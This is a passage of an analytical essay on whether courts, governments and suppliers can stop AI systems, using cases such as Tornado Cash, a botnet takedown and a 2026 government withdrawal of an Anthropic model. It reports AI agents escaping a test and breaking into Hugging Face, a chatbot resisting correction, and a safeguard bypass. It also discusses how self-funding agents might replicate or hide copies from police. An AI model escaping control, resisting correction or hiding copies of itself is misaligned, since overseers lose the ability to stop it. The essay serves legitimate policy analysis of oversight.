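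Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to throw out the charges for lack of evidence. At a hearing in 2026 his lawyers argued that building a mixer that never held its users' money was lawful, while prosecutors said he had profited from money laundering. yyctrader reported in *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* that Failla signalled she might not decide soon. Crypto Valley Journal reported that she was considering dates in late 2026 for a retrial. The DeFi Education Fund warned in its brief to the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any programmer whose code other people later misused.

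Prosecutors got around part of that objection by treating the website and the network of relayers as part of the mixer, along with its contracts. People still had to design, run and pay for both. Storm and his partners could have changed or closed the website, even though they couldn't close the pools.

Jailing Storm can't get the program switched off, however, because he has no way to stop withdrawals. The judge in the Hi-Tech case jailed two executives until they recalled their products, but they had the power to start a recall. Courts generally don't hold people in civil contempt for failing to do something they can't do.

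Prosecution might still discourage other programmers from giving up control, or from building a mixer at all. But if prosecutors base their cases on the parts that makers still run, a cautious maker might run even less and leave the website and relayers to strangers.

### A botnet that a judge could cut off

A program can run on many computers and still be within a court's reach. In 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet that sent spam from hijacked computers around the world. Like Tornado Cash, Waledac had no single machine that police could unplug. But its operators wanted to keep giving it new instructions, and the hijacked computers looked for them at a list of internet domain names.

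That February a federal judge in Virginia ordered 277 of the domains cut off, without warning the operators. All 277 ended in .com, and VeriSign, the company that managed every .com address, was in Virginia. The operators had registered many of the names through firms in China, but the judge didn't need those firms' cooperation, or even the operators' identities.

The order wasn't enough on its own, because the hijacked computers could also pass instructions directly to each other. Microsoft and outside researchers disrupted that channel by technical means. The computers remained infected, but the botnet's operators had largely lost the ability to direct them.

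Waledac was vulnerable because its operators kept control of it. A program that accepts new instructions needs a route for receiving them, and a court may be able to block that route or take it over. The makers of Tornado Cash closed the route themselves, but this also meant they could no longer improve the pools, repair them or adapt them to the sanctions.

### What the program could not do

A capable AI system might not face that trade-off, because it could adapt without instructions from anyone. Tornado Cash could only take deposits and pay them out again. It couldn't plan a response when its users left, look for new ones or offer Titan's competitors a higher fee. It couldn't earn money either, though it had no bills because users paid the fee each time they called it. An AI agent with its own funds might be able to do some of these things. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and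 colleagues, 2026) lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers of combining AI and crypto, but says that researchers still have to work out which of these threats are realistic.

Tornado Cash was also easier to keep running than an AI system would be. Its calculations were small enough for thousands of computers to repeat them as a routine part of keeping the ledger, so none of the computers' owners had to decide to host it. A large AI model needs far more computation, so someone has to supply it with expensive chips and electricity.

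No one could repair Tornado Cash either. On 6 December 2026 researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that the mathematics behind Tornado Cash's zero-knowledge proofs was no longer secure. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported that attackers could exploit the weakness with today's computers. The four ether pools then held about 306,000 ether, worth some $444 million, and a single forged proof could empty them, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). Some other applications with the same weakness can replace the faulty part after a vote, but the Tornado Cash pools can't be changed, so the researchers told users to withdraw their money.

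## Whom an order can reach when an AI system must be stopped

Unlike Tornado Cash, a large AI model needs specialised chips, a building that can power and cool them, and a connection to its users. People other than the developer supply nearly all of these. If the developer refuses to switch a system off, or has lost control of it, a court or agency can try giving orders to those suppliers.

### What a running AI system needs

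*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes the levels at which someone could shut an AI system down, from the chips and their power supply to the network and the software. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical means to carry out a shutdown order. The owner is often a company other than the system's developer, such as a cloud company whose technicians can disconnect a rack of chips. Those technicians would be in much the same position as Harlow's packers.

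| What the system needs | Who supplies it | Who could order it withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | One main manufacturer and three makers of memory | Export-control agencies, for new chips |
| Data centres and their staff | Mostly five American companies | Courts and agencies with power over the owner or the site |
| Electricity | Usually the local grid, with generators as backup | Courts and agencies with power over the grid company or the site |
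| Network access | Many internet providers, fewer large network companies | Telecoms regulators and courts |
| Money | Customers or a sponsor, through banks and card networks | Courts and sanctions agencies |
| The model | The company that serves it, or nobody once a user has a copy | Governments with power over that company |

Chips have the fewest suppliers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for the four leading American chip designers and joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Governments already use this bottleneck. The US Commerce Department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and Just Security notes that it has done so fairly regularly for chips going to China. In November 2026 it issued another rule to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille,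 *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). But a chip that is already in a rack can keep working for years, so these orders mostly limit what a target can build later and do little about a system that is running today.

Data centres are a better place to stop a running system. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these companies for their computing, so American officials who wanted to cut off either developer would need to contact very few firms.

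The remaining 29% is still a lot of computing. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and service to customers, so the capacity outside the big five was two to three times what OpenAI used. A single AI agent needs a tiny fraction of that, which a small hosting company could supply.

An order can also stop more than the AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that someone can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one internet address or many. If a judge ordered the power cut to a large cloud company's data centre, the AI system would stop, but so would the software that shops and hospitals ran there. To target only the AI system, the enforcer has to know which machine it is on.

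An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out who is running an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped an internal test of their hacking abilities and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with its own defences, but did not know where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. Until then, a judge who wanted the agents switched off would not have known whom to order, even though a well-known American company was running them.

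Money is easier to cut off for now, because most AI systems belong to companies that pay their bills through ordinary banks. Cryptocurrency is an exception, but Allen and colleagues find that it is not widely used for payments. They also say that nobody has shown rigorously when decentralised networks of computers can compete with the big cloud companies on cost.

Even when an enforcer knows whom to order, it needs a law that gives it the power. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined forty laws, standards and company policies written to govern AI, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Three of those cover systems already in operation. The best known is the European Union's AI Act, which requires a business using a high-risk system to suspend its use when the business has reason to think the system is dangerous. The Act also requires a built-in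 way to halt the system, but doesn't let a public authority use it. European authorities can instead take a system off the market.

No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security that power. For now, American officials have to rely on laws written for other purposes, and they used one in June 2026.

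### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Two days later Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

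According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the officials first spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed. The government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without explaining the threat, according to a source at the company, but Fable stayed up.

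At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Lutnick's ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as outside it, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and it took effect at once. He hadn't ordered Anthropic to shut the models down, and American citizens could lawfully have gone on using Fable. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

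Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls stayed in place for everyone else.
- On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again.

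Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Officials could stop Fable through Anthropic because people could use the model only through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. The model's own goals, if it had any, made no difference. In terms of the four ways an order takes effect, the company probably obeyed because it feared a penalty or accepted that an official order had to be followed. The model stopped because the people who ran it withdrew their service. If Anthropic had refused, the government could have tried the cloud companies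 next.

The legal basis for the order was shaky. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable only exchange text with it and never receive the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make it up. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also calls it odd that Lutnick justified a ban on all foreigners by citing a provision about military intelligence in particular countries. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it covers remote use of a model. He notes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

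In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the order, Anthropic disputed the evidence and objected to the process but said it was complying. The first lawsuit that the Harvard Law Review mentions came eleven days later, on 23 June. In July, the official who runs export controls told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026). A large company with a great deal to lose will often comply first and argue afterwards, so an official can stop its product for weeks without ever having to show that the order was lawful.

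Officials may not need an order. According to Perez, OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 model that month because the government asked it to, and complied under protest. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI first released the model to a short list of partners that the government had approved. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described a de facto licensing system for AI models, with rules that the administration had not published.

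This was close to the easiest case an enforcer could have. The government knew who ran the model, the company was American and didn't resist once it had a formal order, and the model didn't resist either. Anthropic also reports that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, shutting off Fable did very little to keep that attack away from anyone. One of the models it tested, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese company that Lutnick couldn't have stopped with a letter.

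### Models that people have already downloaded

Lutnick's letter would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June. As Rozenshtein explains, anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. People in many countries could easily have downloaded the weights in the three days before the letter. Commerce could still have made Anthropic take the files down, but that would not have affected copies people had already downloaded. Similarly, the injunction in the *Paramount* case didn't bind people who had bought the books before the court issued it.

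*Open-weight models*, whose developers have published the weights, seriously limit what orders can do. The developer can't withdraw a downloaded model, can't add a filter to it and usually can't see who is using it. American export rules may not apply either, because they contain an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review thought this exception might have helped Anthropic, but it seems to fit a model that anyone can download much better than one that never left Anthropic's servers.

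A copy of the weights still does nothing until a person or a program loads it onto suitable chips. How much of the table above still applies depends on the size of the model. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote about running a model called Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. Its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, as is common. That fits in the memory of a good laptop, which can run the model without a data centre, a cloud account or, once the file is on it, an internet connection. Police can seize a laptop if they know about it, but not every laptop that might hold a copy.

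A model with a trillion parameters, compressed the same way, takes up 500 gigabytes and needs several data-centre chips. Most people who want to run one will rent those chips from a cloud company, and a court can order the company to stop renting them out. The company may not know which model its customer is running, so somebody has to tell it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't use export controls to stop advanced AI from spreading. That seems right for models whose weights are already public. But a government that can no longer control a large model's weights may still control the machines needed to run it. If the model is small enough to run on a laptop, the government has lost control of the machines too, and models of that size are getting better.

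### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

The Fable case is a single, favourable example. Perez also looked at what usually happens when an AI system causes harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026, when it held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his questions and studied the other 1,400.

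Two language models did the first round of coding. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each read every incident without seeing the other's answers, and answered three main questions:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm?
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could anything have stopped it, and if the means didn't exist, was the missing piece technology or legal authority?

Perez settled disagreements using rules he had set beforehand and judged the hard cases himself. The first question removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

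Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete, as when a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol days after one had run into a small child. The line is not always clear, because he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. A catalogue of harms will also tend to leave out cases in which someone stopped the system in time, because they rarely make the news. The 80% therefore describes reported failures and doesn't measure how often people manage to stop AI systems in general.

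Of the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32. Most stops therefore came through an organisation, much as the first step of the three-step argument predicts. The company withdrawals are weaker support for that step, because many of those companies were probably worried about their reputations and had no order to obey.

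Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in principle in every one of the 972 cases where none occurred. In 340 of them, somebody already had the means to stop the system and didn't use them. Of the other 632, 506 lacked legal authority and 126 lacked technology. An example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years, but no one had both the power and the duty to suspend it. An example of missing technology is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras couldn't distinguish from the bright sky.

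The balance between the two was completely different for different kinds of harm and system:

| Cases where a stop was possible but absent | Missing legal authority | Missing technology | Legal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that only produce an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
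| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Systems that act by themselves over several steps | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row is mostly about machines that fail too fast for anyone to react, so it is weak evidence on whether anyone has the technical means to stop software that keeps running after a judge has told its owner to stop it. Of the row's 30 cases of missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. In the Tesla crash, the missing technology was a sensor system that could spot a lorry in time. No court order could have supplied that, and the driver did not die because Tesla was beyond a court's reach.

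Perez found only two systems that resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. The other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Perez's data end before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Autonomous systems were stopped more often than systems that only produce an output, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems do more dangerous things. He also warns that the models' answers matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

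The split between legal and technical gaps is the least certain of the main findings. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, which scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez recorded whether a gap was legal or technical only after settling disagreements, so nobody knows how often the models would have agreed on that. When he rechecked 24 cases on which they did agree, chosen for their difficulty, he changed five. He also decided in advance to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, while accepting that no technology can reliably filter them out. Someone who gave more weight to the lack of a reliable filter would count many of those cases as technical gaps. The contrast between physical harms and the rest is much too large to be a coding accident, but the overall count of 506 to 126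 could easily have been different under another reasonable convention.

### Agents that pay for themselves

The incident record can't show what happens when a system no longer has an owner, because there are hardly any such systems yet. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, try to work out what one would need. They describe four levels of independence, and at each level the agent still depends on somebody:

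1. **Tool-assisted.** The agent can carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, its computing and its money. Anyone who can cancel those accounts can stop it.
2. **Self-funding.** The agent holds money of its own and earns enough to cover its costs. It still runs on a particular provider's machines or through a particular account, so the provider can stop it by closing that account, however much money it has.
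3. **Replicating.** The agent can pay for new copies of itself, so it survives the loss of any one copy. It now depends on hosting companies as a group, and on conditions staying roughly as they are, because it can't change its methods much.
4. **Self-modifying.** The agent can also rewrite its own strategies and code when conditions change. It no longer needs its developer for anything. It still needs chips, electricity, a network and customers, and other people own the first three.

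An order to the developer works at level 1 and often at level 2, but may achieve nothing at level 4. Orders to hosting companies can work at every level if the enforcer can find the copies.

Two conditions separate the levels. Level 2 requires the agent's expected income to at least cover its running costs: model use, paid tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Level 3 requires new copies to appear faster than existing ones are removed.

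The two conditions are connected because copies cost money. Suppose each copy of an agent earns $50 a day and costs $40 to run, and starting a new copy costs $200. Each copy saves $10 a day, so it can pay for one new copy every 20 days, and the number of copies can grow by about 5% a day. If hosting companies remove 8% of the copies each day, the total shrinks by 3% a day and halves in just over three weeks. If they remove only 4%, the total grows by 1% a day and doubles in about ten weeks.

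Now suppose the running costs rise by a fifth, to $48. The surplus drops from $10 to $2 and the growth rate from 5% to 1%, so removing 4% a day is more than enough to shrink the population. An enforcer that can't find many of the copies may therefore still be able to shrink the population by raising the copies' costs or going after their customers. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a small, steady share of the copies is removed each day. A single order that covered every host at once would stop all the copies, however fast they had been multiplying.

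It's unclear whether any agent today could meet even the first condition for long. The best evidence is about ability. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and people pay well for that sort of work. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

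The cost of running an AI agent varies widely. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. An agent that used as much would have to earn nearly $900,000 a year to break even. Most agents would use far less, and a downloaded model can be much cheaper to run than the models OpenAI's staff use.

Together, these results suggest that some agents can already do software work worth more than it costs them. None of the studies tested whether an agent could find its own customers, get paid, and keep doing so for months without a human stepping in. Customers might also hesitate to pay a supplier with no person or company behind it, because they would have no one to sue if the work went wrong.

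The choice of model affects who can be ordered to stop an agent. An agent that relies on Claude or GPT has Anthropic or OpenAI as a supplier, and either company can close the agent's account in seconds if it can identify the account. An agent that runs on downloaded weights has no such supplier, and if the weights are small enough for cheap hardware, it also has a great many possible hosts.

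## Does needing fewer people put a target beyond enforcement?

An AI agent that runs on downloaded weights needs fewer people than Harlow's owner did and can replace them more easily, but that alone doesn't put it beyond the law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome also has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought's report on coups offers an explanation of why they would fail against leaders who seize power, and work on gradual disempowerment offers one for whole institutions.

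### Leaders who replace their followers

Military coups are rare in established democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting one another to do the same. A general who wants to seize power has to change what thousands of people expect.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a tenth of an army can defeat the rest. Most soldiers want to avoid killing their comrades and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who dislike the coup go along with it, because each assumes that the others have accepted it.

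Plotters still need other people after they take power. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back. The country couldn't function well without the cooperation of people outside the army.

AI could help a plotter at both stages. Robots loyal to one person could supply the loyal tenth, and the plotter would only need the other robots to do nothing. Davidson pointed out that military robots programmed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis would leave a small loyal force unopposed, though an engineer might think that design safe. After the coup, AI workers could replace people who went on strike. Forethought adds that the new ruler could then replace even the supporters who had helped.

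A democracy might buy such robots for ordinary reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an arms race, a country that fails to adopt better AI systems may look irresponsible. Davidson thinks a president could also present obedient robots as normal practice, because existing drones don't check whether their orders are legal. He thinks the US Constitution was meant to limit the president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its text would forbid a robot army that obeys the president.

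Company executives would find a coup harder than a president would in some ways. They have the best access to their own AI, but they would have to hide its loyalty to them, whereas a president can demand loyal systems openly. The company's staff might notice the loyalty, or someone might discover it years later by testing a stored copy of the model. The company would also have to extend its secret control to hundreds of different military systems, because a general-purpose model probably wouldn't control the weapons directly. Davidson told AXRP that this might be impossible.

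All of these scenarios require AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and most also require robots that can fully replace soldiers.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Strong states rely on loyalty and sacrifice, which AI agents can only simulate, and agents that act autonomously might break the law or undermine the regime. Automation would also leave these states with many redundant and disaffected citizens.

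The point about loyalty is weaker than it looks, because a ruler doesn't need machines to feel loyal if they reliably do as he says. But if he can't tell whether they are reliable, depending on them is a serious risk, which might deter a cautious ruler. The disaffected citizens matter only if they can still put pressure on the state, and they may have lost much of that ability when they lost their jobs.

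### Institutions that stop needing the public

People can be disempowered gradually without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep governments and markets working for them explicitly, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need people. A state that needs skilled workers pays for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to give its soldiers political rights. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people.

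The closest thing to a test is the *rentier state*, whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens. Citizens therefore have less influence over the government, which can spend the oil money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's wealth, its government could similarly fund itself by taxing AI profits.

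Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the police and the courts. Governments can't antagonise the police and army too much, because the people in them might overthrow the government or refuse to defend it. Individual officers can also refuse to carry out an order. AI could weaken both checks while making surveillance much more effective. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, ordinary people might no longer understand them well enough to use them.

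A government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies might never ask a court to restrain them. The companies would then escape enforcement even if every bank and cloud provider were willing to obey an order. The three-step argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the enforcer wants to stop the target.

If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this remedy could shift the problem elsewhere, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

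In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios of this kind leave out society's reaction. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. He points out that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's Communist Party controls its economy more tightly.

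One of his complaints isn't quite fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments, markets and culture would correct one another, and argue that the corrections can backfire. They also say a revolt might fail because police with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down early.

Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but a weaker one that they would succeed. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters could bargain because studios needed their scripts, and AI might remove that kind of dependence. His critique is most convincing about timing. People who expect to lose their bargaining power can use it while they still have it, and the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. This makes societies less likely to drift into step 2 without resistance,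 but it does little to show that resistance would work once institutions had stopped needing people. Jedlička also accepts that governments might suppress such revolts, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before anyone revolted.

### Which refusals stop an activity

Forethought and Kulveit et al. focus mostly on how many people a leader or an institution needs. A simple model with invented numbers shows that it matters at least as much how easily those people can be replaced.

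Suppose an activity needs several inputs and halts if every supplier of any one of them stops. An input has m suppliers, and each of them stops with probability p after a court order, whatever the others do. The chance that they all stop is p^m, so the chance that at least one carries on is 1 − p^m. The activity survives only if every input has at least one supplier left, which gives:

Chance of a halt = 1 − the product of (1 − p^m) over all the inputs

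Suppose an online business needs at least one bank, one hosting company and one engineer to keep running. It has two banks, each with a 90% chance of stopping, one possible host with an 80% chance, and three engineers, each with a 70% chance. If they all decide independently, the chance that both banks stop is 0.9², or 81%, and the chance that all three engineers stop is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance that the business halts is therefore 1 − (0.19 × 0.2 × 0.657), or 97.5%.

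Now let the business use AI instead of engineers, then find a way to do without banks, and finally find nine more hosts:

| What the business needs | Chance of a halt if suppliers decide independently | Chance of a halt if one shared cause decides for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bank (2 available), a host (1) and an engineer (3) | 97.5% | 90% |
| A bank (2) and a host (1) | 96.2% | 90% |
| A host (1) | 80% | 80% |
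| A host (10) | 10.7% | 80% |

If suppliers decide independently, getting rid of all the engineers lowers the chance of a halt by only about one percentage point. Finding nine more hosts lowers it by almost 70 points, even though the business needs no fewer people. Having substitutes for the last needed input can therefore reduce the chance of a halt much more than cutting headcount does.

The engineers mattered so little because any one of them could do the whole job. If they had different skills and the business needed all three, the chance that at least one would stop would be 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, before counting the banks and the host. Replacing those three with AI would weaken enforcement far more than replacing three interchangeable engineers. Among employees, the ones who matter most to enforcement are therefore those nobody else can replace, such as the only person who understands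 the payment system.

The extra hosts matter so much because the business no longer depends on anyone else. If it still needed a bank and an engineer, having ten hosts would lower the chance of a halt only from 97.5% to 88.9%.

Suppliers don't decide independently. The last column of the table assumes the opposite extreme, in which one shared cause, such as how seriously everyone takes this court, determines every decision. All ten hosts then make the same choice, so extra hosts give the business no protection. But the court also gains nothing from the business needing several inputs, because the banks are the most willing to stop and have already stopped in any case where the host or the engineers would.

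Real cases fall in between. Brazil's internet providers behaved almost like a single supplier because they all answered to one regulator, whereas Titan carried on when most of Ethereum's other block builders refused. In the model, if there is an even chance that a single decision covers all ten hosts, and each host otherwise decides alone, the chance of a halt is about 45%. An enforcer facing many suppliers therefore gains a lot by finding someone who can give orders to them all.

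AI staff are also likely to make correlated decisions. Given the same unlawful instruction, a thousand copies of one model will tend to respond alike, whereas a thousand employees can each decide whether to obey. AI staff may also have a single supplier. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid interfaces, and warns that a failure at one of them could affect many companies at once. A court order against one of them could have a similar effect. A manager who replaces a thousand employees with Claude depends on Anthropic for all of that work, and Anthropic could withdraw Claude in an afternoon. The manager can escape that dependence only by running a model on machines that Anthropic and its competitors don't control.

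### Arresting a hermit and seizing a machine

The model counts only refusals to cooperate, but an enforcer can also use force, so needing nobody's cooperation is not enough to put someone beyond the law. If a hermit who grows his own food and has no bank account or employer starts shooting at hikers, the police can still arrest him.

But the hermit is easy to arrest because he is alone. Until now, anyone who wanted to hold off the police has needed many helpers, and a court could give those helpers orders. Most of President Yoon's guards stood aside after investigators warned them that they could be prosecuted, but robots would have had no reason to fear prosecution.

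AI might therefore let someone be as independent as the hermit and much stronger. Building an army is currently slow and visible because it takes so many people, any of whom might report it. Forethought describes a company whose AI systems replace all its employees and build a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones to neutralise officials. No company can do anything close to this today, and the scenario assumes that the government doesn't notice the danger until too late. Still, the hermit objection would fail if a target needed nobody and could also beat the police, as in this scenario.

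Seizure raises the same issue for AI systems. Police can take a server without the consent of its user or of the software running on it. This is a strong objection to step 3, because today's AI systems can't physically stop anyone from unplugging the computers they run on. But the enforcer has to find those computers and have jurisdiction there.

Enforcement also requires that people can do without the system. Kolt notes that shutting down an AI agent may be impractical in high-stakes settings, where doing so would cause large losses. If an agent schedules operations for a group of hospitals, a judge could order its servers switched off, but patients would suffer. The hospitals' dependence on the agent would protect it from being shut down, even if it depended on other people for everything.

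The threat of seizure might also influence an agent's behaviour. Kolt doubts that sanctions would reliably deter AI agents, and says people might be reluctant to design agents to respond to sanctions if this could lose them business. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, however, that incentives can work on an agent without feelings as long as it is goal-oriented, meaning that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results.

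If such an agent needs servers to reach its goal, it should probably act to avoid losing them, either by obeying the law or by copying itself to a machine the police don't know about. It has to obey if only one machine can host it, but it may find hiding easier if there are ten.

### New needs for chips, power and repairs

A leader who replaces officials with AI needs chips, electricity and people to maintain the machines. The leader may simply have replaced dependence on officials with dependence on these, which would be a problem for step 2.

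How long it would last depends on when AI systems can look after themselves. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra, defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as AI systems and robots that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to run power stations, mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make chips. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly couldn't do this yet.

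In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without humans. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

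Lee's main reason is that physical technology takes longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had seen small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. Humanoid robots are even harder, because they lack the touch and precision of a human hand and need frequent repair. Chip factories also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

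Cotra thinks that robots' limited intelligence holds them back more than their bodies do, and AI is improving quickly. Companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what chip workers know, and future systems might work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Neither Cotra nor Lee has decisive evidence. Lee's examples are a good warning against assuming that a working prototype will soon be in wide use, but AI helped design and repair those earlier robots less than Cotra expects it to help with future ones.

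Cotra and Lee agree that AI could do without specialists before it could do without people, which matters for enforcement. Cotra imagines workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical task an AI system tells them to do. She thinks a few thousand might be enough to sustain a large AI population. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because a mine in Chile needs somebody on site, but he expects this stage to arrive a decade or more before robots can do everything people can.

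A court could still give these workers orders, but each would be easy to replace, like the engineers in the model, and might not know what the work was for. The chip specialists they had replaced would have been far better placed to stop the system.

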